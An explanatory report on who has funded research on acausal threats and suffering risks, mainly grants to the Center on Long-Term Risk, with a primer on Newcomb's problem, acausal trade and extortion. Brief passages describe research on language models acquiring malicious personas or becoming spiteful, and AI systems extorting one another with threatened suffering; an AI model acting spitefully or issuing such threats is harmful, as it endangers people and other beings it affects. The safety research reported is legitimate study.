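# Who has funded research on acausal threats and suffering risks, and why

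## What acausal conflict is, and which organizations appear in the record

Acausal conflict is conflict between agents that have no causal contact. They can't exchange messages or observe each other, so each has to act on a model of how the other reasons. A few researchers study whether such agents could bargain with or threaten one another, and whether the threats could cause vast suffering. Much of this work is closely related to AI safety, because the agents best able to model each other this way would probably be very capable AI systems.

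Research on acausal conflict concerns threats between agents who never meet, and a donor has to decide whether it is worth funding. The subject can look confused if only the effects of an act count in favor of doing it. Some philosophers disagree, and on their view a choice might matter mostly for what it implies about choices made elsewhere. The disagreement comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

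### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice: it put in the million if it expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and left that box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual payoffs:

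| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose an act based on what it would cause. The prediction has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can change it. If *q* is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever the value of *q*.

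Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. The expected value of each choice therefore depends on how likely the million is given that choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000 (a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000). EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and on these payoffs it does so whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

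The usual complaint against CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even someone who faces a perfect predictor and gets the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can still accept that a person who expects to meet the predictor next week has good reason to become someone who takes one box, since the prediction depends on that disposition. Under CDT, this preparation can be rational even though taking one box is a mistake. A third approach, updatelessness, removes this mismatch by having the agent act on the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, so it takes one box when the time comes.

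### Two agents who predict each other

A Newcomb-like problem is any choice whose outcome depends on a prediction of the chooser's decision or on something correlated with that decision, so the argument also applies without boxes or a superhuman predictor. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb-like problem when the players are psychological twins. Two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so CDT recommends defecting. But each player knows that the other thinks the same way, so cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too.

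With these illustrative payoffs, EDT favors cooperation only if the chance that the other agent makes the same choice exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This threshold is much higher than in Newcomb's problem. The need for strong evidence carries over to everything that follows, so even someone who accepts EDT has to ask how closely a distant agent's reasoning resembles their own.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning among strangers superrationality. In one of his games, twenty players who cannot communicate can each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets it only if no one else asks. A player who expects the others to reason identically should ask with a probability of one in twenty. If all the players do this, someone wins about 38% of the time, whereas no one wins if they all simply ask.

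Acausal trade does not require the agents to be alike. *Acausal trade*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, perhaps with no direct evidence that the other exists. In its example, one agent's goals need time and the other's need space, and either agent could find itself in a universe rich in the wrong resource. Some made-up numbers show why they might trade. Suppose each agent has an even chance of being in a suitable or an unsuitable universe. In a suitable one, it can produce 10 units of what it values. In an unsuitable one, it can produce 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other agent. An agent that works only for itself can expect 5.5 units. If both agents work for the other whenever their own universe suits the other better, each can expect 10.

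Prediction enforces this bargain, rather than a court or reputation. A partner who can predict that an agent plans to accept help and give none will not help in the first place. The partner also might not exist. With the numbers above, and assuming that a partner helps only those who would help it, the policy is still worth adopting if the chance of such a partner is better than one in ten. But real goals are much messier than time and space, and an agent may have no idea which partners are likely or what they want. The wiki entry's answer is to spread favors over possible partners in proportion to their probability. This is coherent, but the whole difficulty then lies in estimating those probabilities. Trade also requires that each side can predict the other well and that the weaker side has something worth offering.

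Acausal extortion uses the same mechanism to make a threat. The target never receives a demand and learns of the threat only by thinking hard about which agents might exist and what they would do. For example, one civilization might want as many monuments as possible and be indifferent to animals, while a second, which the first can never reach, cares a great deal about animal suffering wherever it happens. The first civilization could adopt a policy of breeding and tormenting huge numbers of animals unless its model of the second shows it putting up monuments.

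The reasoning that makes acausal trade possible can also make an agent worth threatening. A target that follows CDT refuses, because building monuments here cannot cause anybody there to stop. A target that follows EDT may well comply, because building the monuments is favorable evidence about what the builders predicted and hence about what happens to the animals. An updateless target might escape the threat by adopting a policy of refusal, since the builders would then gain nothing from the threat and would use up resources carrying it out. The main dispute about the credibility of such threats is whether a sensible extortionist would make them at all.

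### Suffering risks and the use of threats

This field's supporters worry about s-risks, short for suffering risks. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means large compared with expected future suffering. A catastrophe could therefore involve more suffering than Earth has ever seen and still not qualify, if the future was likely to contain far more anyway.

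Most s-risks are also existential risks, which are threats to end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks* notes that if fulfilling that potential would itself involve suffering on an astronomical scale, fulfilling it would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. This explains why a donor can care about s-risks without putting humanity's survival first.

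DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by origin. Incidental ones are side effects of some large project, natural ones arise without any agent's involvement, and agential ones come from intentional harm by beings with great resources. Threats are agential, although the extortionist need not be cruel, since the monument builders in the example have nothing against animals.

A threat works by promising what the target most wants to avoid. If the target cares about preventing suffering above all, an extortionist has reason to threaten suffering, and the more the target cares, the more leverage the threat gives. If the target gives in, it loses resources and may encourage further threats. If it refuses, the extortionist may carry out the threat, perhaps because it had committed itself in advance and misjudged the target. This would cause real suffering that neither party wanted for its own sake. This reasoning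 holds equally well for agents who do meet, so much of the research applies to both acausal and ordinary conflict.

Four terms recur in the funding record, and they differ in how far they depend on acausal reasoning. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which depends on it entirely, is the argument that an agent should promote the values of distant agents who reason similarly, because its choice is evidence of theirs. A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats towards something whose loss does little real harm. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, whatever its outcome. Surrogate goals and SPIs could help against extortion from another universe or in an ordinary negotiation. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate and avoid conflict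 in ordinary, causal interactions, so a grant for Cooperative AI is not by itself a grant for acausal research.

### Organizations and their changes of name

The central recipient in the record is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London. According to its entry on the EA Forum, it began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

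The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, according to CLR's *Transparency*, last updated in October 2026. Volunteers did all of the work in 2013. In 2015, two predecessors of EAF, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out CLR's activities. CLR moved into an independent British charity only at the end of 2021. Before then, its finances were part of EAF's, and because EAF also ran other projects, a gift to EAF was not necessarily a gift to CLR. EAF lists itself as in formal liquidation as of 16 December 2024, and it ceased operations in 2025.

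The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also makes grants through the CLR Fund, a pooled fund separate from its own budget. Only some of CLR's own research is about acausal questions. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports work under three headings, one of which covers both "acausal safety" and SPIs. The acausal safety work includes advice for the people overseeing AI systems on how to prevent high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. The other headings cover experiments on how language models acquire malicious personas, and methods for judging when an intervention against s-risks is likely to help. A grant of general support to CLR could have paid for any of this work.

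CLR lists Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional donors. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It had taken its current name by March 2025, when that name appeared in EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, an entry on a charity the nonprofit had endowed to support research in Cooperative AI.

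Its stated interests seem to have shifted. The Polaris entry, last edited in December 2023, lists decision theory and game theory among the fields the organization funds. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, edited in April 2026, mentions neither. It describes the focus as conflict (for example through Cooperative AI), catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and AI welfare, and it lists CLR as a past grantee. Forum users edit these entries, so an omission proves little, but the mission statement in Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, also leaves out decision theory.

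Macroscopic Ventures and CLR have had board members in common. A company-register extract on onlineinfo.ch lists Ruairi Donnelly as president of Macroscopic's board and Jonas Vollmer as a member. Both sat on CLR's board in 2022, when Donnelly chaired it. A grant from Macroscopic to CLR is therefore weaker evidence of an outsider's approval than the same grant from a funder without such ties, though the overlap is not improper and is hardly surprising in such a small field.

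Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that its mission is unchanged and that it still works with Good Ventures, while expanding its work directing other donors' money. Before the name change, it made grants as Open Philanthropy.

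## Grants and donations to the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013 to 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent nothing in 2013 and $28,422 in 2014. Nine years after its founding, it was asking donors for as much as $3,180,000. The growth in between is hard to follow because doing so requires separating CLR's finances from those of its former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), and converting currencies. From 2018, CLR includes its finances in "EAF core", a part of EAF's finances. Its figures for 2019 to 2021 are in Swiss francs, and its budgets since 2022 are in pounds, sometimes with a dollar version.

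Institutions provided only part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) money. In an older version of its transparency page, CLR's list of funding sources began with individual supporters who had pledged a percentage of their income to effective charities. Their gifts don't appear in foundations' grants databases, so a list of institutional grants leaves out an unknown share of CLR's income.

### Grants from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

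In July 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,000,000 over two years for EAF. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019) describes the grant as support for "some aspects of its research and general operations". This is narrower than general support, but Open Philanthropy did not specify which aspects. It classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community and had mixed feelings about EAF's work.

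The recipient was EAF as a whole, not CLR alone. CLR says it gave up its other projects in 2019 to concentrate on research. A grant made that year therefore probably did more for s-risk research than the same grant would have in 2016, but it is unknown how much of the money went to that research.

The next large sum came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide where their own money goes. Its first money, about $2 million in 2019, came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received it from Tallinn. A grant to CLR "from SFF" is therefore best understood as a grant from Tallinn, made with outside advice.

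The advice comes from a small panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. Each estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at every level of funding. For example, a Recommender might think that a charity's first $100,000 would keep its best researcher and that the next $100,000 would pay for a nicer office. Her estimates for that charity would start high and drop sharply after the first $100,000. The donor similarly decides how much to defer to each Recommender. An algorithm then takes the Recommenders in turn and assigns money to the applicant that each one thinks would do the most good with the next dollar. The Recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

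Because of this design, one enthusiastic panel member can be enough to get a charity funded. SFF intends this and warns that its lists don't represent the panel's average opinion.

For the second funding round of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,218,000 from Tallinn for general support of CLR, payable to Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc. Unlike the 2019 grant, this one named CLR as the organization it was meant to support. Only the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, received a larger grant ($1,417,000). CLR received roughly an eighth of the total, which was about $9.6 million. Six people evaluated the applications, and three of them, Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed to let SFF name them.

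The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a much smaller recommendation for CLR, $200,000 from Tallinn, again for general support. Recommendations in the round totaled $34.33 million, so CLR's share fell from about 13% to less than 0.6%. SFF notes that some recommendations may never become grants, for instance if the logistics prove too difficult.

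The 2025 round had twelve Recommenders: six in the main group, three in a group focused on fairness, and three in a group focused on freedom. The main and fairness groups recommended nothing for CLR, and the freedom group recommended $83,000. A simulated Recommender, which SFF built by averaging the judgments of all twelve, recommended the remaining $117,000.

Averaging the judgments of twelve evaluators can direct money to a charity that most of them passed over. For example, if every evaluator ranks a charity eighth and has money for seven, none of them funds it. It can still come out near the top of the average, because each evaluator's favorites may look worthless to the others. CLR's $117,000 could mean that several evaluators thought it fairly good and few thought it among the best. One very keen evaluator could also have raised the average, so the figure is weak evidence of broad support.

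CLR is absent from several other rounds, including those in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In both rounds, any single Recommender could keep a grant off the endorsed list, but a donor could still make that grant, so CLR's absence does not prove that Tallinn gave it nothing.

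The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) (2023) listed no grant to CLR in the second half of 2023 either, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which recommended about $19 million in all, lists none. The lists include only successful applicants, so CLR may have been rejected or may not have applied. SFF also ran rounds in late 2022 and early 2023, which the $1,418,000 total from 2021 and 2025 doesn't cover, so that total is a minimum for what SFF has directed to CLR.

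### Donors without published amounts

CLR gives no amounts or dates for the support it received from Macroscopic Ventures and Community Foundation Ireland. This is a serious gap because Macroscopic could easily have been CLR's largest donor. Macroscopic gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 alone, according to the EA Forum, which also has no figure for CLR.

CLR's older transparency page did not mention Macroscopic, but it listed only examples of CLR's institutional donors, so the omission doesn't show that Macroscopic began giving later.

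Community Foundation Ireland may have been passing on a private donor's money, as community foundations often do at the request of donors who hold accounts with them. If so, we can't tell from the foundation's name who chose CLR or why.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, also gave grants for experiments on how AI models become spiteful, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The researchers first considered how the goals a model forms early in training affect its later behavior. They then investigated whether a model trained by reward on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only what another loses, becomes spiteful in other settings. Spiteful AI would matter for s-risks, but these experiments concern ordinary training and don't depend on acausal reasoning.

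| Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | General support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | July 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | Some aspects of EAF's research and general operations | In part, and to EAF as a whole |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2021 | $1,218,000 | General support of CLR | Yes |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $200,000 (recommended) | General support of CLR | Yes |
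| Cooperative AI Foundation | By 2025 | Not stated | Experiments on spitefulness in AI models | No |
| Foresight Institute | By 2025 | Not stated | Experiments on spitefulness in AI models | No |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| Community Foundation Ireland | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

The three amounts in the table add up to $2,418,000. This total is only a rough guide to what these two funders provided, because it combines a grant to EAF, a grant to CLR and a recommendation that may not have become a grant.

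### The funding shortfall of 2023

CLR ran short of money about a year after Tallinn's large grant. It cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. With these and other savings, it had enough money to cover six months of costs.

CLR blamed the shortfall on unnamed recent events. It was writing near the end of 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed that November, along with a foundation that had become one of effective altruism's largest funders. That collapse is the most likely explanation, although none of the grants in the table came from FTX. Losing a large funder can hurt charities it never supported, because its former grantees turn to the remaining funders.

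A fall in Macroscopic Ventures' wealth may have contributed. According to the EA Forum, it had around $550 million in equity in September 2021, mostly in assets it could not easily sell, and around $200 million in assets in July 2022, a drop of almost two thirds. However, there is no direct evidence that Macroscopic cut its support for CLR.

CLR set three fundraising goals:

| Goal | Amount | Resulting runway | Intended use |
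|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Gain time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reverse some of the budget cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | Expand the team slightly |

The minimal goal of $750,000 would have covered three more months, which implies that CLR was spending roughly $250,000 a month, or $3 million a year. If that was the budget after a 30% cut, the original budget was about $4.3 million.

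The main goal fits this estimate fairly well. Six months of reserves would have been worth $1.5 million. Adding $2,170,000 gives $3,670,000 for twelve months, or about $306,000 a month. This is between the reduced budget and the original one of about $357,000 a month, as expected if CLR planned to reverse only some of the cuts. Still, CLR may have calculated its goals differently, and the estimate could easily be off by several hundred thousand dollars a year.

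On these numbers, Tallinn's $1,218,000 in 2021 would have covered about five months of the reduced budget. Open Philanthropy's grant of $500,000 a year would have covered about two months of each year. CLR was much smaller in 2019, so that grant probably mattered more at the time than this comparison suggests.

CLR told a prospective donor that it might have to shrink if it missed even the minimal goal, though it thought short-term insolvency very unlikely. It later recorded that its 2023 budget was significantly smaller than its 2022 budget.

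### Later budgets and the appeal for 2026

CLR has published a budget for each year from 2022 to 2025, showing what it planned to spend. Its audited accounts, which the Charity Commission for England and Wales publishes, show what it actually spent. CLR's *CLR Fund* rules out grants to CLR or its affiliated projects as a conflict of interest, so gifts to the fund can't pay for CLR's own researchers. But CLR also says that either CLR or EAF may pay out the fund's grants, so the total spending in CLR's accounts may include money for outside researchers as well as the cost of its own work.

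CLR made its appeal for 2026 after a difficult year. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left in August. Departures in 2024 and 2025 also forced CLR to scale back its work with the wider s-risk community.

CLR asked for $400,000 to meet its target budget and keep twelve months of reserves. It planned to use the money for:

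- one to three researchers for experiments on AI personas, the characters that language models take on
- one researcher for "strategic readiness", the study of when and how to act against s-risks without making things worse
- a community coordinator
- computing power for experiments

None of these positions is for acausal research. The closest is the community coordinator, whose duties would include coordinating researchers who work on acausal safety, finding promising researchers, and working with community members who have connections at AI companies. A donor who gave to this appeal to expand acausal research would mostly have funded other work. But the donation would also have added to CLR's reserves, which help keep existing staff employed, including anyone who works on acausal questions.

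The $400,000 is much less than CLR sought three years earlier and would have covered less than two months of its estimated 2023 budget. But the earlier appeal was meant to rescue an organization with six months of runway, and the later one to expand an organization that wanted to maintain a year's reserves. CLR didn't say whether the target already took Tallinn's $200,000 into account. When it updated its transparency page in October 2026, the latest budget there was still for 2025, and CLR gave no result for the appeal.

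### Comparison with Cooperative AI

Some of the same people put far more money into cooperative AI. In May 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the EA Forum, in September it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

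The grants and recommendations to EAF and CLR whose amounts were published total $2,418,000, and the $15 million alone is about six times that. But the true gap between the two fields could be smaller, because the Cooperative AI Foundation can spread its money over many years, and the CLR total leaves out individual donors and everything CLR received from Macroscopic.

Macroscopic's equity also grew from around $45 million in late 2020 to around $350 million by the end of May 2021. The $15 million would have been a third of its equity at the first date and about 4% at the second, so the size of the commitment is weaker evidence of Macroscopic's priorities than it might seem.

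Neither commitment was for acausal research. At most, they show that a funder close to CLR was willing to spend heavily on preventing conflict between AI systems. That aim makes sense even to people who think acausal threats are impossible, and it is much easier to explain to a university than acausal research is.

### How much paid for acausal research

Most of the money with a published amount was general support, which an organization can use as it likes. Suppose a charity spends $1 million a year, including $200,000 on acausal questions, and receives another $100,000 in general support. If we divide the grant in proportion to the charity's existing spending, $20,000 went to acausal research. But if the charity used the money to hire someone to run experiments, the grant added nothing to acausal research. And if the charity would otherwise have had to dismiss its acausal researcher, the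 whole $100,000 might count.

The size of a general grant is an upper limit on how much acausal research it paid for. Tallinn's 2021 grant of $1,218,000 could have paid for any amount from zero to the full sum. Narrowing that range requires knowing what CLR would have done with less money, which the grant alone does not show.

Grants for a specific purpose have a similar problem. When the Cooperative AI Foundation pays for experiments on spitefulness, CLR may be able to spend more of its own money on acausal safety, but only if it would otherwise have paid for the experiments itself.

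CLR's staff list is a better guide to the likely amount. In 2022, CLR had ten researchers in two groups. Clifton led a group of seven that worked on conflict between AI systems. Emery Cooper, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cook made up the other group, which covered ECL and decision theory along with forecasting, AI governance and several other subjects.

Only Cooper worked mainly on ECL that year. Kokotajlo worked on a model of ECL before he left for OpenAI, and Cook spent most of his time on how quickly to spend money on AI risk and on whether a civilization from Earth would ever meet aliens. So a little more than one researcher in ten worked mainly on a subject that depends entirely on acausal reasoning. Counting everyone in the smaller group would give three in ten, which is clearly too high.

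The share of CLR's spending that should count as acausal research also depends on how that research is defined. Clifton's group studied surrogate goals and ways of preventing commitment races, in which each side rushes to commit first and both may end up with incompatible commitments. CLR also believed that the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) made cooperation between AI systems more important. Most of CLR's research was therefore relevant under the broadest definition, but counting all of it as spending on acausal questions would be misleading because it also applies to ordinary conflict.

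With the narrow definition, we can make a rough estimate for 2023. If the nine remaining researchers all stayed and CLR spent $3 million, each researcher cost about $330,000, including a share of overheads. Cooper planned to keep working on ECL, so this is also an estimate of what CLR spent on it that year. It's probably somewhat high, because CLR's budget also paid for fellowships, retreats and career advice. But Cook expected that he might contribute to ECL too, which would make the estimate too low.

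Counting publications would be a poor substitute for this kind of estimate, because CLR leaves much of its research unpublished. It thinks that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. CLR could have worked on acausal threats even in a year when it published no papers on them.

By 2025, acausal safety seems to have been a small part of CLR's work. CLR grouped it under one heading with safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and most of the new work there was on SPIs, including draft policies to propose to AI companies. The acausal safety work consisted mainly of summaries of earlier internal research. The plans for 2026 have a separate heading for SPIs but none for acausal safety. CLR still intended to ask the acausal safety community for advice on its SPI proposals, and thought it might combine them with efforts to get AI systems to think about decision theory.

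Cooper has since moved to the lab at Carnegie Mellon that Macroscopic helped set up. If she continues her work on ECL there, a Cooperative AI budget may now be funding some acausal research, which would not appear among CLR's grants.

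## Small grants for acausal and bargaining research

General support for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) can't be traced to particular research, but grants from the CLR Fund, which pays outside researchers and students, usually can. CLR lists 46 grants from September 2018 to March 2026, each with an amount and at least a one-line description. They total $1,391,501, £190,655 and €2,500, or roughly $1.6 million. More than half of the money went to unrelated subjects, such as wild animal suffering and a master's degree for someone moving into AI policy.

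### Two ways of counting

The narrow count includes a grant only if its description is mainly about acausal interactions or a non-causal decision theory such as evidential decision theory (EDT). Three grants qualify, worth $108,953 plus £1,200 together, or about 7% of the fund's total.

The wide count also includes other work on decision theory, research on bargaining and cooperation, and support for students the fund's managers expected to work on related questions. It comes to eleven grants worth $784,212 plus £6,200, nearly half of the total.

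| Recipient | Paid | Amount | Purpose | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2018 | $27,450 | Acausal interactions between AI systems | Narrow and wide |
| Arif Ahmed | 2019 | $81,503 | EDT | Narrow and wide |
| Tim Parker | 2026 | £1,200 | Acausal interactions between advanced AI agents | Narrow and wide |
| Johannes Treutlein | 2020–2022 | $144,579 | Master's degree in computer science | Wide |
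| Anthony DiGiovanni | 2020–2021 | $83,343 | Graduate studies in statistics | Wide |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2021 | $81,000 | What it means for agents to cooperate | Wide |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2021 | $100,000 | Graduate studies in computer science | Wide |
| University of Michigan, for Michael Wellman | 2021 | $251,060 | Design and evaluation of bargaining agents | Wide |
| Sylvester Kollin | 2023 | £3,000 | Updatelessness and choice under unawareness | Wide |
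| Nathaniel Sauerberg | 2023 | $15,277 | SPIs that rely on cryptographic commitment | Wide |
| Sung En Chiang | 2024 | £2,000 | The cheating problem in SPIs | Wide |

Both totals depend on a few judgment calls. Ahmed's grant makes up three quarters of the narrow count, but it paid for philosophy of decision theory in general. If only research on acausal interactions counts, the total falls to $27,450 and £1,200.

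The narrow count could also arguably be larger. Updatelessness is a non-causal approach to decisions, but it was only part of what Kollin proposed to study. Stiennon worked on open-source game theory, in which agents can read each other's source code and so predict each other directly. This is close to acausal reasoning, although the agents may well be in contact. Oesterheld is a leading researcher on acausal questions, but the fund paid for his time as a doctoral student and didn't tie the money to one project.

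The wide count could grow too, if it included grants that are near the subject but whose descriptions don't mention bargaining or decision theory. Samuel Martin received $78,165, and later £26,000, to connect research on groups of AI systems with catastrophic scenarios. A four-person team got $20,000 to model cooperation in technology races. Paul Rapoport got $9,000 for work on games between agents that follow infra-Bayesianism, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning in a world too complex for the learner to model fully. Julia Karbing got £10,355 for a doctorate partly about safety among multiple AI systems, and Kollin got a further £39,180 for a master's degree in the philosophy of science.

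| Change to the rule | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| None | $108,953 + £1,200 | $784,212 + £6,200 |
| Leave Ahmed out of the narrow count | $27,450 + £1,200 | No change |
| Move Kollin, Stiennon and Oesterheld into the narrow count | $289,953 + £4,200 | No change |
| Drop Treutlein, DiGiovanni and Oesterheld as students | No change | $456,290 + £6,200 |
| Add Martin, the four-person team, Rapoport, Karbing and Kollin's degree | No change | $891,377 + £81,735 |

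Even on a generous count, grants linked to acausal research total less than $300,000 over more than seven years. Bargaining research received much more, but almost a third of that money came from a single grant to an American professor.

Hein de Haan received €2,500 in 2024 for research on "Timeless Sentientism". The title suggests timeless decision theory, which is closely related to updatelessness, but CLR gives no further description, so the grant is hard to classify. Including it would hardly change either total.

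### Why the managers approved the grants

Two to four managers have decided on each of the fund's grants by simple majority. CLR has published the managers' reasons for most grants made up to 2021, sometimes including their doubts.

Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. His grant freed him from teaching for a year and doubled the hours he could spend on research. The managers wanted to learn whether acausal interactions between AI systems are possible and, if so, what they imply for effective altruists' priorities. They thought the subject was neglected because only a handful of people had done scholarly work on it. This is a modest case for a grant, since finding that acausal interactions are impossible would also have been useful. The managers mentioned no reservations about Kokotajlo. By 2022 he was working at CLR.

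Ahmed, then a reader in philosophy at Cambridge, already had a book on evidential decision theory and had run a conference that drew AI safety researchers. The fund paid £66,000 to cover his teaching for a year, partly so that he could write another book. The managers hoped that a better understanding of Newcomb-like problems would eventually help advanced AI systems compete less destructively. They also wanted academic philosophers to take the shortcomings of causal reasoning more seriously, and saw the grant as practice in funding academics. But they weren't sure the work would ever apply to AI safety.

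They had doubts about Ahmed's grant because a philosophy book is far removed from the design of an AI system. Wellman's work was much more practical, but they disagreed about its merit.

Wellman, a computer scientist, works on empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers simulate different strategies against one another, estimate the payoffs, and analyze the game those payoffs define. The method is useful when a game is too complicated to write down directly, as a negotiation between learning systems usually is. Wellman proposed to extend it and use it to design and test bargaining agents. The grant paid for part of his and a senior scientist's time, a graduate student, travel, and computing over two years.

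The managers thought this could draw researchers' attention to bargaining problems and give them training environments and ready-made algorithms. They concluded that the grant was "a bet worth taking", partly because of Wellman's record and his interest in AI safety. None of their stated reasons for the grant, the fund's largest, involves acausal interactions, so someone who dismisses acausal extortion could have approved it for the same reasons.

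The managers were similarly unsure whether Stiennon had chosen the best methods. He wanted to prove theorems about what it means to be "trying to cooperate". CLR needed such a definition for its own agenda because it wanted agents that reliably cooperate with any other agent trying to do the same. The grant let Stiennon spend a year on this instead of working in industry.

The grants to students mainly paid for their time. DiGiovanni estimated that his first payment of $36,081 would spare him about 15 hours of teaching work a week for 15 weeks, which is $160 an hour, although part of the money was for tuition. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the grantmaker Adam Gleave weakly favored paying $100 for an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time and leaned against paying $200, though he would go four times higher or lower depending on the person. By that standard,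 DiGiovanni's time was fairly expensive, but within the range a funder might pay for someone it rated highly.

It was less certain how the students would use the time. Treutlein planned to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error alongside each other. He took the idea from CLR's research agenda, and he had also co-written a paper defending EDT. But the managers knew he did not intend to make s-risks his main subject, and they hoped only for occasional contributions.

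### Grants to former colleagues

Three recipients had worked for CLR: Treutlein, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala. Pulver was moving into AI governance, and Sotala studied the mind as a collection of interacting agents. Together they received $260,059, about 16% of the fund's total. Of their grants, only Treutlein's is in the wide count.

For both Treutlein and Pulver, two of the three managers had worked with the applicant. They disclosed this, said they had considered the conflict of interest carefully, and noted that the third manager also supported the grant. They added that grants within their network were especially cost-effective to make, though they were also spending time getting to know other applicants.

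Former colleagues can be useful judges, because funders often know very little about an applicant and someone who has worked with him for a year knows a lot. But approval took only two of the three votes, so the two former colleagues could have approved either grant without the manager, who was the only outside check.

The Long-Term Future Fund handled a similar case differently in 2021. When Adam Shimi applied for a grant to do research with Evan Hubinger, one of the fund's managers, Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion, according to the fund.

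The managers said Sotala's research was better suited to a grant than to a job at CLR because it was distinct from CLR's priorities.

In Oesterheld's case, the managers mentioned no conflict of interest. Two of the four who approved his grant, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, later became his close collaborators on acausal research. This doesn't make the grant improper, and Oesterheld had a strong publication record, but the people best qualified to judge work on this subject often work on it too.

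### The decline after 2022

The fund's research grants fell from about $410,000 in 2021 to $95,000 in 2022, $45,000 in 2023 and $23,000 in 2024. The only one in 2025 was for $1,300. These figures count each grant in the year of its first payment, leave out teaching buy-outs and convert pounds at $1.25. The fund still gave students about $145,000 in 2024, but it has paid nothing for study since then. Its three grants between January 2025 and March 2026 total about $8,000.

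Grants for acausal research had largely stopped earlier. On the narrow count, the fund made none between October 2019 and March 2026, when Parker received his £1,200. On the wide count, almost all of the money was committed by the end of 2021.

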